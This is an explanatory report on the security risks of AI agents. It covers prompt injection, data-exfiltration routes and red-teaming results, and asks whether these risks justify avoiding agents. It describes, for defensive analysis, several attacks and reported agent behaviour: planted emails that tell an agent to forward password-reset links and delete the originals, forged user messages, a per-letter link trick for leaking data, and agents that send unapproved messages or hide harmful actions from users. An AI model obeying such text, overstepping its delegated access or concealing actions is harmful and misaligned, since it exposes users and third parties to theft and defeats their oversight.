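# Security risks of AI agents for individuals and enterprises, and whether they justify avoiding agentic software

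## What AI agents do and where their security risks come from

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a web browser, an email account, a file system or a program that runs code. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as "summarise my inbox" or "fix this bug", and the agent works out the steps and performs them.

To do their work, agents need kinds of access that security engineers usually try to keep from programs. In Scientific American's *OpenClaw*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly says the problem lies in the design, because agents "need to read your files, access your credentials, execute commands" and interact with outside services to be of much use. With that access, an attacker's text or the agent's own mistake can lead to theft, leaks or deletions. Whether that justifies avoiding agents, restricting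 them or waiting depends on how the harm happens.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot without tools takes in text and returns text, and a person carries out any action that follows. An agent acts on its own output, checks the result and repeats the process.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of agent designs, write this loop out formally. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $O_t$, such as a web page or the text of an email, which shows only part of the state of the world. It then updates its memory:

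$$M_t = \mu(M_{t-1}, O_t, Z_{t-1}, E_{t-1})$$

Here $Z_{t-1}$ is the plan from the previous step and $E_{t-1}$ is the result of the previous action. The language model generates a new plan $Z_t$ from the memory and the observation, then selects an action $A_t$, usually a tool call, based on the plan and the memory. The action changes the world, the agent receives the result, and the cycle repeats. This loop matters for security because observations go into memory, and memory influences every later plan and action, so a sentence the agent reads at step 3 can still affect what it does at step 30.

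Many products also keep memory from one session to the next, so the influence can last for weeks. They store credentials, often as tokens (strings of characters that a service accepts in place of a password). They also accept add-ons such as skills, which give an agent new instructions or tools and often come from third parties. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting tools to agents. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) criticizes it for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources without noticing what the combination allows.

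Readers may already know agents as AI browsers, coding agents or office assistants. AI browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet, have a built-in agent that can act inside the user's logged-in sessions, so if the user is signed in to a bank, the agent effectively is too. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, read a project's files, edit them and run commands. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, notes that Anthropic has made "auto mode", which spares users from approving each action, the default in Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Office assistants, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, work with an organisation's mail and documents. OpenAI announced its own, ChatGPT Work, in July 2026. Willison found it very powerful and extraordinarily confusing, which is a concern in software that holds credentials.

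OpenClaw is the best-known self-hosted personal agent, meaning one that runs on its owner's computer. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025 as free, open-source software. It calls an outside company's language model and takes orders through chat apps such as Telegram or Signal. Version 2.0 added shared cloud sessions in August 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*). According to its developers' documentation, OpenClaw can run arbitrary commands, read and write files, use network services and, if the owner connects WhatsApp, send messages to anyone. In May 2026, the default for a single trusted owner was to run commands on the computer without asking for approval. As a protection, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and do not process the message, according to OpenClaw's *Security*.

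### One planted email

Suppose a user asks their AI assistant to summarise forty unread emails. One, from a stranger, contains an ordinary business enquiry followed by instructions for the assistant to forward any password-reset messages to an outside address and then delete them. Willison uses a planted email of this kind as his example.

With a chatbot, the user pastes the forty emails into a chat window, and the model summarizes them. The planted paragraph may have no effect, or it may distort the summary, for instance by making the model leave out a warning or present a fraudulent phone number as genuine. The user could act on that and lose money. But the chatbot cannot forward or delete anything, and it has access only to what the user pasted. Willison points out one way it could still leak private text: if the software can load an image or show a link for the user to click, the web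 address can carry the text to whoever runs the site. He has recorded similar attacks against ordinary chat products since 2023, and says vendors usually fixed them promptly by blocking the route the data took.

An agent with full access to the mailbox, including the right to send, is in a different position:

1. The agent opens all forty emails through its mail tool. The stranger's paragraph now sits in the same stream of text as the user's request.
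2. The model generates a plan. It may ignore the paragraph. It may also treat it as part of the job, and since these models do not behave identically every time, the same email can fail on Monday and work on Tuesday.
3. If the paragraph takes hold, the agent searches the mailbox for password-reset messages and forwards them. The mail server sees a legitimate account sending mail and lets it through.
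4. The agent deletes the originals.
5. It returns a perfectly good summary of the other emails.

The attack required only an email address; the attacker did not have to guess a password or break into a computer. The attacker can also take over other accounts by requesting a password reset at a shop or a bank, waiting for the agent to forward the link, and choosing a new password. The user is unlikely to notice at once. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, which reports on a public attack competition, stresses that users tend to see only an agent's final response, so an attack can succeed without leaving a trace there.

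The theft was possible because the agent had what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. A mailbox with sending rights provides all three in a single tool. If any one is missing, the data cannot reach the attacker. Sabotage requires less, because an email can cause an agent to delete a folder even if the agent cannot send data out.

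The technique is generally called prompt injection, a term Willison coined by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. In direct prompt injection, the attacker writes to the model, for instance by messaging a bot that accepts strangers. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a file. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* notes that locking out strangers does not prevent the indirect kind, because the content can carry the attack even when only the owner can message the bot. Jailbreaking is a different technique, in which a person tries to persuade a model to break its maker's rules, and any embarrassment usually falls on the maker.

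In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses "agent hijacking" as another name for indirect prompt injection. A slightly wider definition is more useful for assessing harm, where hijacking means that an agent uses its user's access to carry out an attacker's aim, however the attacker got in.

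Computer scientists knew about this problem long before language models. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates code) on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics there, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the system's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, even though the user had no permission to change that file. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using authority the attacker lacks. Hardy concluded that the compiler was acting on authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart. The email agent has the same problem in a worse form, because a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. The UK National Cyber Security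 Centre's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* calls it an "inherently confusable deputy".

Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate permission for each file, so that debugging output could go only where the user was entitled to send it. This resembles least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the access its task needs, which Jerome Saltzer stated in 1974 (quoted in Seamons, 2017). An agent needs only read permission to summarise an inbox. Without permission to send or delete, it cannot complete steps 3 and 4, even if the email fools it. Organisations often grant more access than the task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that cyber agencies from five countries wrote together in 2026, gives the example of an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

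### Four sources of risk

Hijacking is the risk that gets the most attention. Abstention, which means not using agents at all or not using a whole class of them, removes the risk that a user's own agents will be hijacked. If no agent reads the mailbox, none can follow the instructions planted in an email. The attack need not be clever. OpenClaw's developers write that most failures they see amount to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

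An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Asked to tidy the inbox, it may delete a thread the user needed or send a salary figure to the wrong person. Arunkumar and colleagues observe that once a model can modify files or run code, its errors become concrete failures, whereas a chatbot would only have produced incorrect text. Sometimes the agent follows an instruction too literally. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates because they cause reboots. Tight permissions, backups and human approval of deletions help prevent or limit such damage, but filters for malicious text don't, because these errors don't involve any. Avoiding agents removes this risk too, though people can make similar mistakes when they do the work by hand.

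The agent program, its skills and its stored credentials create risks separate from those of the model itself. A skill advertised as improving email summaries could secretly copy the mail to a stranger. This is ordinary malware and doesn't need to fool the model, but a skill can also contain planted instructions that hijack the agent. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes how hidden instructions in a skill can enter the assistant's memory. The company sells security products, so it has an interest in raising alarm, but the mechanism is plausible. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers also publish malicious tools under names that resemble legitimate ones.

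Agents can make credential theft more damaging because they store so many credentials in one place. According to TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about*, the security firm Hudson Rock documented a case in which password-stealing malware took a victim's entire OpenClaw configuration file, which holds keys to every service the agent connects to. Most malware of this type targets browser passwords and session cookies, so people without agents are also at risk, but an agent adds a more valuable target. Avoiding agents removes that added risk. For people who have already tried one, uninstalling it does not necessarily cancel the tokens it received, and copied tokens may keep working until the user revokes them at each service.

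Finally, other people's agents can harm someone who doesn't use one. If a person emails someone whose agent is hijacked, the attacker can read their correspondence in the recipient's inbox. A hijacked agent can also write to its owner's contacts, and a fraudulent message from a friend's real account is more convincing than one from a stranger. When CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, it found cases in which attackers tricked them into sending phishing emails more easily than they tricked leading American models. Businesses that use agents can expose their customers in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker compromises a scheduling add-on in a company's support system, moves to the agents that handle billing and refunds, and reaches the accounts of customers who may never have used an agent themselves.

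An individual cannot reduce this last risk by avoiding agents. An organisation can do somewhat more by barring agents from its own systems and setting conditions for its suppliers, but it cannot control whether its correspondents use agents.

### Choices between full use and none

Because the sources of risk differ, avoidance can be complete or partial. An organization can reject all agents, or ban one class of product and allow the rest. For example, an employer might forbid AI browsers, which act inside every logged-in session, but let its programmers use coding agents in an isolated environment. In March 2026 Chinese authorities did something similar when they restricted state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks from running OpenClaw on office computers.

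Restricted use means keeping agents to low-risk tasks, with limited access and human approval of important actions. OpenClaw's developers, who say there is no "perfectly secure" setup, advise starting with the smallest access that works and widening it as confidence grows. For the inbox, they suggest having a separate agent with few or no tools read untrusted mail and pass only a summary to the main agent. The planted paragraph could still distort that summary, so this reduces the damage but does not rule out the attack.

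Waiting to use an agent differs from abstaining only if someone can name the condition that would end the wait, such as better results in attack tests or a product that always asks before it sends anything.

The choice can also vary by task within one household or company. An NCSC official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* argues that a system may be a poor use for language models if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. By that test, a firm could refuse to let an agent approve payments but let it sort public documents. Sometimes it is better to drop the task. If most of the forty emails are newsletters, unsubscribing is safer than using any agent.

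To choose among these options one needs to know how much risk the agent adds compared with doing the task another way, and for whom. The alternative is never riskless. People who read their own email fall for phishing, and a human assistant with the mailbox password can be careless or dishonest. If $p_a$ is the probability of a loss with the agent and $L_a$ its average size, and $p_b$ and $L_b$ are the same quantities for the best alternative, the added risk is

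$$p_a L_a - p_b L_b$$

which could in principle be negative. Nobody has good values for all four terms. Laboratory tests report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, but $p_a$ also depends on how often attackers try and on how often the agent errs unaided. $L_a$ depends mostly on what access the user has granted.

These quantities vary widely between people. A student's mailbox might contain little beyond course notices, while a system administrator's receives password resets for an entire company. Part of the loss can also fall on friends, customers and colleagues who had no say, so an agent that seems worthwhile to its owner may not be once their losses are counted.

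## Why agents can be misled by the text they read

A person could safely read the planted email in the inbox example, which contains no virus. It can still mislead an agent because language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data. Training or a filter might be able to add one.

### Commands, data and the next token

Databases once had a similar weakness, and engineers largely fixed it. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that the same fix will not work for language models.

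SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. Suppose a staff directory lets visitors type a surname and shows them a phone number. A careless programmer pastes whatever the visitor typed straight into the command:

```sql
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

The database takes the apostrophe in O'Brien as the end of the name, tries to read the rest as part of the command, and returns an error. Nobody attacked anything here, but part of a name has turned into code, and someone who chose the characters carefully could turn it into a command of their own. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query:

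```sql
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = ?
```

The program sends the command with a gap where the name goes and sends the name separately, so whatever the visitor types can only be a name to search for. According to David C, SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare, because a decade of leaks led to better defaults.

A language model has no such gap. Software splits all the input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token from everything that came before. In the inbox example, the sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and all forty emails. The developer can add a sentence saying that the emails are only data. This helps, but that sentence is also just tokens in the sequence, and the stranger's paragraph can counteract it. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way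 that SQL injection attacks can be".

A model without a built-in boundary might still learn one, and developers try to teach it. They put markers around each piece of text to show whether it came from the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train the model to obey the user and treat a tool's output as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether this works in four models in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity which marker surrounded a piece of text. They used identical text with every marker, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. Then they marked real user messages as tool output. The probes still classed the text as the user's, with an average probability between 76% and 88% depending on the model, which means the models were identifying the speaker mostly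 by how the text sounded.

The confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probes measured the planted command as least like the user's words, and 70% of the time when they measured it as most like them. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the models had only 20 to 120 billion parameters and larger ones might differ. The security researchers Schneier and Raghavan (2026) say in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* that researchers do not yet know how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from the way companies train them, so the NCSC's "may never" seems about as strong a claim as the evidence allows.

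Could a filter in front of the model do the separating instead? Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved a limit on one kind of filter and checked the proof by computer. Let $f(x)$ measure how unsafe a prompt $x$ is, with anything below a threshold $\tau$ counting as safe. The filter $D$ rewrites prompts before the model receives them. Suppose that it leaves every safe prompt unchanged, that it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways (it is continuous), and that the space of possible prompts has no gaps. Now move from a safe prompt towards an unsafe one. The filter changes nothing all the way to the edge of the safe region, and since it cannot jump, it cannot change the prompt at the edge either. There is therefore some prompt $z$ with

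$$f(z) = \tau \quad \text{and} \quad D(z) = z$$

and the filter has failed to make everything strictly safe. This rules out less than it may seem to. A filter that simply refuses some prompts does jump, so the theorem does not cover it. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude better training, changes to the model's architecture, checks on its output and human review.

### Forged context

The NCSC's comparison treats an attack as an instruction hidden among data. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, May 2026) argues that this is too simple. It gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is real. An agent that ignores every such statement will also ignore true ones. Much of the work people want from agents involves acting on what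 third parties write, such as meeting requests and bug reports, so a rule against following anything in an email would make agents much less useful.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian borrow from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, in which a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. The norms concern who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and under what authority it moves. An attacker can forge any of these. In the inbox example, a crude attack orders the assistant to forward password-reset messages. A subtler one makes it look as though the user has already agreed that a colleague should receive them. The subtler email may not contain an order at all. (Agent data injection, a related attack, plants false data for the agent to rely on.)

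OpenAI reached a similar view from its own products. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through false pretences. It adds that spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. In one 2025 case, outside researchers wrote an email falsely claiming that the assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's details to an outside system. The email worked on ChatGPT in half of the tests.

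The formal result in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian is short. Let $o$ be everything the agent can observe when it decides, including its memory and the results of any checks. Suppose two situations produce the same $o$: in one the department head approved the refund, and in the other an attacker invented the approval. If the agent pays with probability $p$ after observing $o$, it pays with probability $p$ in both situations, so

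$$\underbrace{p}_{\text{pays the forged claim}} + \underbrace{(1-p)}_{\text{refuses the genuine claim}} = 1$$

and at least one of the two errors has a probability of one half or more. A more intelligent model can't escape this, since the information it would need is missing. A human clerk with the same email and no telephone couldn't either.

The theorem does not show that such a pair of situations exists for any particular agent, as the paper acknowledges. A call to the department head or a cryptographic signature on the approval would distinguish the two situations. The paper argues only informally that an attacker can always find some context the agent cannot check, on the grounds that attackers can invent endless contexts and each method of verification covers only some of them. It also conjectures that the ambiguity will become more common as agents gain autonomy.

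Even where caution makes an agent less useful, the loss may be tiny. An agent that never forwards password-reset messages will occasionally refuse a genuine request, but hardly anyone needs an agent to do this. An agent that refused every emailed claim of approval would cause a finance department much more trouble.

### What the experiments measured

To test detectors, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One version of each email falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to act, for instance under a company policy. The other said only that an automated reply would be fine. They ran both versions through two detectors made by Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, and measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless email.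 The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

The researchers deliberately made the task very hard. They kept the vocabulary of each pair similar, asked for attacks that would fool a careful human reader, and gave the detectors no access to what the user had authorised. The scores show that scanning an email for suspicious wording misses forged authority, but detectors may still catch cruder attacks.

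An assistant running on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, was given the same emails, and its user asked only for a summary. It replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of those without it. Deception therefore caused little of the failure, because the assistant overstepped its instructions almost as often without the false claim. SecAlign, a version of the model trained to resist prompt injection, did worse, replying to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. The training method in *SecPO* (2026) has since proved a better defence, holding three adaptive attacks to a success rate of at most 13.3%, compared with 94.0% for SecAlign.

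A stronger test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both attacker and target. The attacking model wrote an email, and if it failed, a judge model explained why and the attacker tried again, for up to 15 rounds in each of three parallel runs. The attacker got an unauthorised email sent in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the unrefined emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user, which led the target to treat the claimed permission as the user's own. In unrefined emails, the target had recognised that the claim came from the sender and flagged an injection.

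The 96.7% figure counts any unauthorised email as a success, even a routine confirmation, so it does not measure theft of secrets. The attacker could see the assistant's standing instructions, which told the assistant to send email without asking the user whenever it judged sending appropriate. This removed the easiest check. When the researchers barred false claims of permission and allowed only persuasion, the attacks rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. Their success rate was 79.0% on the older GPT-5.2, but the attacking model often broke the rules, and the researchers treat that number as exploratory.

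Two further experiments had no attacker. In one, a colleague's email contained two requests. The first was an internal task that the user had allowed, such as opening a ticket, and the second was a message to an outside contact that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%, as if permission for the task also covered the message. When the user added one plain sentence saying that outside messages needed sign-off, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

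The other experiment covered 300 cases in which someone asked for more than the user had delegated. Without any history, the models carried out 30% to 36% of these requests. After they saw examples of the legitimate requests that person usually made, the rate was 7.0% for Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro. This history helps, but an attacker who shapes the early exchanges could exploit it.

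### Which access makes hijacking costly

If nobody can guarantee that an agent will resist planted instructions, the damage depends on what the agent can access. An agent is at risk of data theft if it has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta", which are access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent that summarises an inbox needs the first two, so the third is the obvious one to remove. Willison (2026) thinks it is usually the easiest to remove, and he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests. Planted text can still distort an answer in that mode, but it has fewer ways to send data out.

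Completely blocking an agent from sending data out takes care, because almost any outgoing request can carry information. Willison describes how Ayush Paul bypassed a restriction in Anthropic's Claude. The web tool refused to open addresses that Claude had made up, but it would follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and a text that led Claude to spell out the user's name by following those links. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

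The trifecta covers only theft, as Willison himself points out in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), and not sabotage such as deleted mail. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
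- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant similar to the one in the inbox example. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so the stranger's email never reaches it. But the user loses summaries of all other mail, and a message from a friend's hijacked account still gets through. Removing B makes little sense for a main inbox, but the user could give the agent a separate mailbox that receives only newsletters. Without C, the assistant reads everything but can't delete messages, and it can send them only to approved addresses or after the user has checked the draft. A user who only wants summaries gives up almost nothing by removing C.

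In a later addition to *New prompt injection papers*, Willison objected that Meta's diagram of the rule marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent with no private data can still do harm if strangers can steer its actions. It could, for instance, send abusive messages from its owner's address. Meta does not present the rule as complete protection. The rule does not cover the agent's own mistakes or a false summary, and approval fails if the user clicks "yes" without reading.

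David C recommends a related rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. The rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent that has just opened a stranger's email, for example, shouldn't be able to forward the user's mail, because the stranger has no right to do so. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that withdrawing tools in this way, before the planted text can take effect, prevents leaks caused by prompt injection. The proof applies to agents that follow a plan fixed in advance, under further stated limits.

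### The agent can do only what its user can do

A common reply to these worries is that an agent limited to its user's permissions adds no danger. The blog post *AI Agents Security* argues this using the example of an online shop whose agent can see the current customer's invoices and the product catalogue, and must pass the same checks as the customer to do anything. If a customer tricks the agent into asking for a neighbour's orders, the shop's system rejects the request, just as it would if the customer had made it directly. The post concludes that there is "no damage the agent can cause that the user cannot also cause".

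For the shop, this is right and a good design, because the agent has the rights of the person typing, so any trickery harms mainly that person. The inbox is different because the text comes from a third party. The user is able to forward password-reset messages to a stranger, but wouldn't. Permissions define what an account may do, and until now the user's judgement has decided which of those things happen. An attacker who hijacks the agent replaces that judgement without having to change the permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a valid credential may open a system without establishing which actions its owner has authorised.

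TechTarget describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak, that attackers could exploit by email. An attacker with no permissions of their own could send a user a message that Copilot might later retrieve as background for its work. The text of the message could then steer Copilot into leaking sensitive information from the user's Microsoft 365 data.

A reader of *AI Agents Security* raised the same problem in the comments, giving the example of a shared prompt that secretly makes an agent buy gift cards for a criminal. The author replied by separating risk to the user from risk to the system. If a fraudster talks a grandmother into buying gift cards, that is a problem for her but not for her bank, whereas fooling the bank's teller would be far worse. This distinction is useful to the bank but doesn't protect the user. It also breaks down inside organisations, as the commenter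 noted, because the user there may be the teller, or a developer with temporary access to live systems. The user's permissions limit the possible loss, but for users like these the limit is very high.

### People are fooled by text too

OpenAI often compares prompt injection to fraud against people. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Businesses accept that staff sometimes fall for scams. For example, some customers lie to get refunds, so companies cap the amount a human customer-service agent can give. OpenAI suggests placing the same controls on AI agents as on a person in the same job.

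The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and phishing misleading. It argues that phishing exploits human inattention, which training can reduce, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that only the vendor can fix. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't settle whether people or agents are easier to fool.

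Schneier and Raghavan wrote in January 2026 that AI models fall for tricks that wouldn't fool a third-grader. A drive-through worker would not hand over the cash drawer because a customer added "ignore previous instructions" to an order. People judge requests using instinct, social norms and workplace procedures, and they stop and ask when something feels off. They can still be fooled. One man telephoned fast-food restaurants pretending to be a police officer and persuaded managers to strip-search employees. The third-grader comparison now looks too strong for the best models and the crudest tricks, given how rarely Sonnet 4.6 fell for the unrefined emails. Attacks that forge context are more like the frauds that fool adults.

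People are also poor at supervising agents. Willison reports a study by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers worked with its coding agent and were asked partway through to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused. Anthropic estimates that its automatic check would have blocked 89% of these commands. The company sells that check, and approving one request after another is a different task from judging a stranger's email, but human judgement is still a lower standard than it sounds.

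Agents differ more clearly from people in speed, scale and reuse. Many frauds against people take days or weeks, so the victim has time to have doubts or tell someone. An agent can read the email, forward the messages and delete the originals within one task. It also opens all forty emails, including those its user would have deleted unopened.

The ability to reuse attacks matters most. An attacker can often buy access to the same agent that the victims use, try emails on it in private until one works, and send that email to thousands of users. A fraudster has no exact copy of a human victim to practice on. Human assistants make somewhat different mistakes from one another, while nearly all copies of one agent may make the same mistake at about the same time. Attacks can also carry over between models. When Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took the best emails they had developed against Sonnet 4.6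 and tried them unchanged on other models, 92.6% of them worked on Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% on GPT-5.2 and 63.3% on GPT-5.4.

Uniformity also helps defenders. Anthropic changed one tool to fix the vulnerability Paul found, whereas no employer can retrain a thousand employees overnight. An agent could therefore be safer than a person on most days and still expose its users to a rare, very large loss.

### From possible to probable

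None of these arguments gives the probability of an attack. Take the forged refund again, and let $q$ be the share of such emails that are forged. If acting on a genuine email gains $G$ and acting on a forged one loses $L$, then acting is better on average than refusing when

$$(1-q)\,G > q\,L$$

If acting on a genuine email saves \$5 of work and acting on a forged one loses \$2,000, the agent should act as long as fewer than about one email in 400 is forged. The impossibility theorem holds whether the true share of forged emails is one in ten or one in ten million. It also does not specify the loss $L$, which for a payment depends partly on whether anyone can reverse it.

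Laboratory demonstrations have a similar limit. Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that showing a system can do something does not establish how often it will. They are writing about agents completing tasks, but the point also applies to attackers. The refined emails against Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. Willison also reports a test, commissioned by Anthropic in July 2026, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against newer Claude models in Anthropic's coding agent. The tests used different agents, tasks and attackers, and the theorem is compatible with both results.

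## Tests in which researchers attack agents

An attack success rate depends on which agent the researchers attacked, what the attackers could see, how many tries they had and what counted as a success. These tests can show that an attack is possible and rank models that faced the same attackers, but a 5% success rate does not mean that one in twenty users will lose money.

### The Gray Swan competition

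Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a three-week public contest with \$40,000 in prizes and published the results in March 2026 as *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. The 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios even though their models were among the targets. Contestants saw the models only under random false names, which made it hard to single out one company.

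One scenario closely resembles the inbox example. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the contestant writes a fake marketing message that sits in the inbox. The attack works if the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, so that the user misses the deadline. Other scenarios involve coding agents that work on copies of real open-source projects, and agents that operate web pages through screenshots and mouse clicks.

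Contestants usually had to keep the attack hidden as well. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model then graded the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on criteria that always included concealment. Every grade had to exceed 7, so an attempt failed if the agent forwarded a secret and then told the user about it.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools such as email or shopping services were the easiest to hijack, at 4.8% of attempts, followed by agents that operated a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). The rate for coding agents may be lower partly because Gray Swan built those scenarios from real transcripts, which probably look more like the material developers use in safety training.

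More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science exam and its attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance with only 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Anyone choosing a model for an agent therefore needs to know how it performs under attack. CAISI, which helped analyse the data, recommends using comparisons like this one to find out.

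These rates are lower than the rate of harmful actions because an attack counted as successful only if it also met the concealment criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those met the criteria, which gives its 8.5% rate. For Opus 4.5, 23.7% of harmful actions met the criteria, so its 0.5% rate implies a harmful action in about 2% of attempts. If an agent forwards a password-reset link and then mentions it, the attacker still has the link, but the user can react.

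The success rate also depends on what is counted. Gray Swan counted every attempt, including drafts that contestants tried but never submitted for judging, and 3% succeeded. Of the 67,634 attacks that contestants submitted, 13% succeeded. Another measure is the number of scenarios in which at least one attack worked, which in the main rounds was 13 of 37 for Opus 4.5 and all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

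After the contest, Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks on every compatible model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One contestant wrote all 63 versions of a template that presents the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, the template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who can beat the most robust model therefore has a good chance of beating the others with little extra work.

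### From one attempt to many

A success rate of 0.5% sounds small, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $n$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^n$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.5\%$, 100 attempts give 39% and 1,000 attempts give 99%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and comparing the formula with published results shows how far off it is. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures for newer models at 1 and 15 attempts. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

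| Model | Attempts | Success on one attempt | Success within all attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 4.7% | 63% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |

The formula overestimates success in every row, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that one task in ten breaks on 5% of attempts and the other nine never break. The average success rate is 0.5%, so the formula estimates that 100 attempts on each task would break 39% of the tasks, but they would break only about 10%.

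The contest fits this pattern. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or some 320 per scenario if they spread them evenly. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, they should have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke 13. A user of such an agent may therefore face very little or considerable risk depending on the task, and the average rate doesn't show which.

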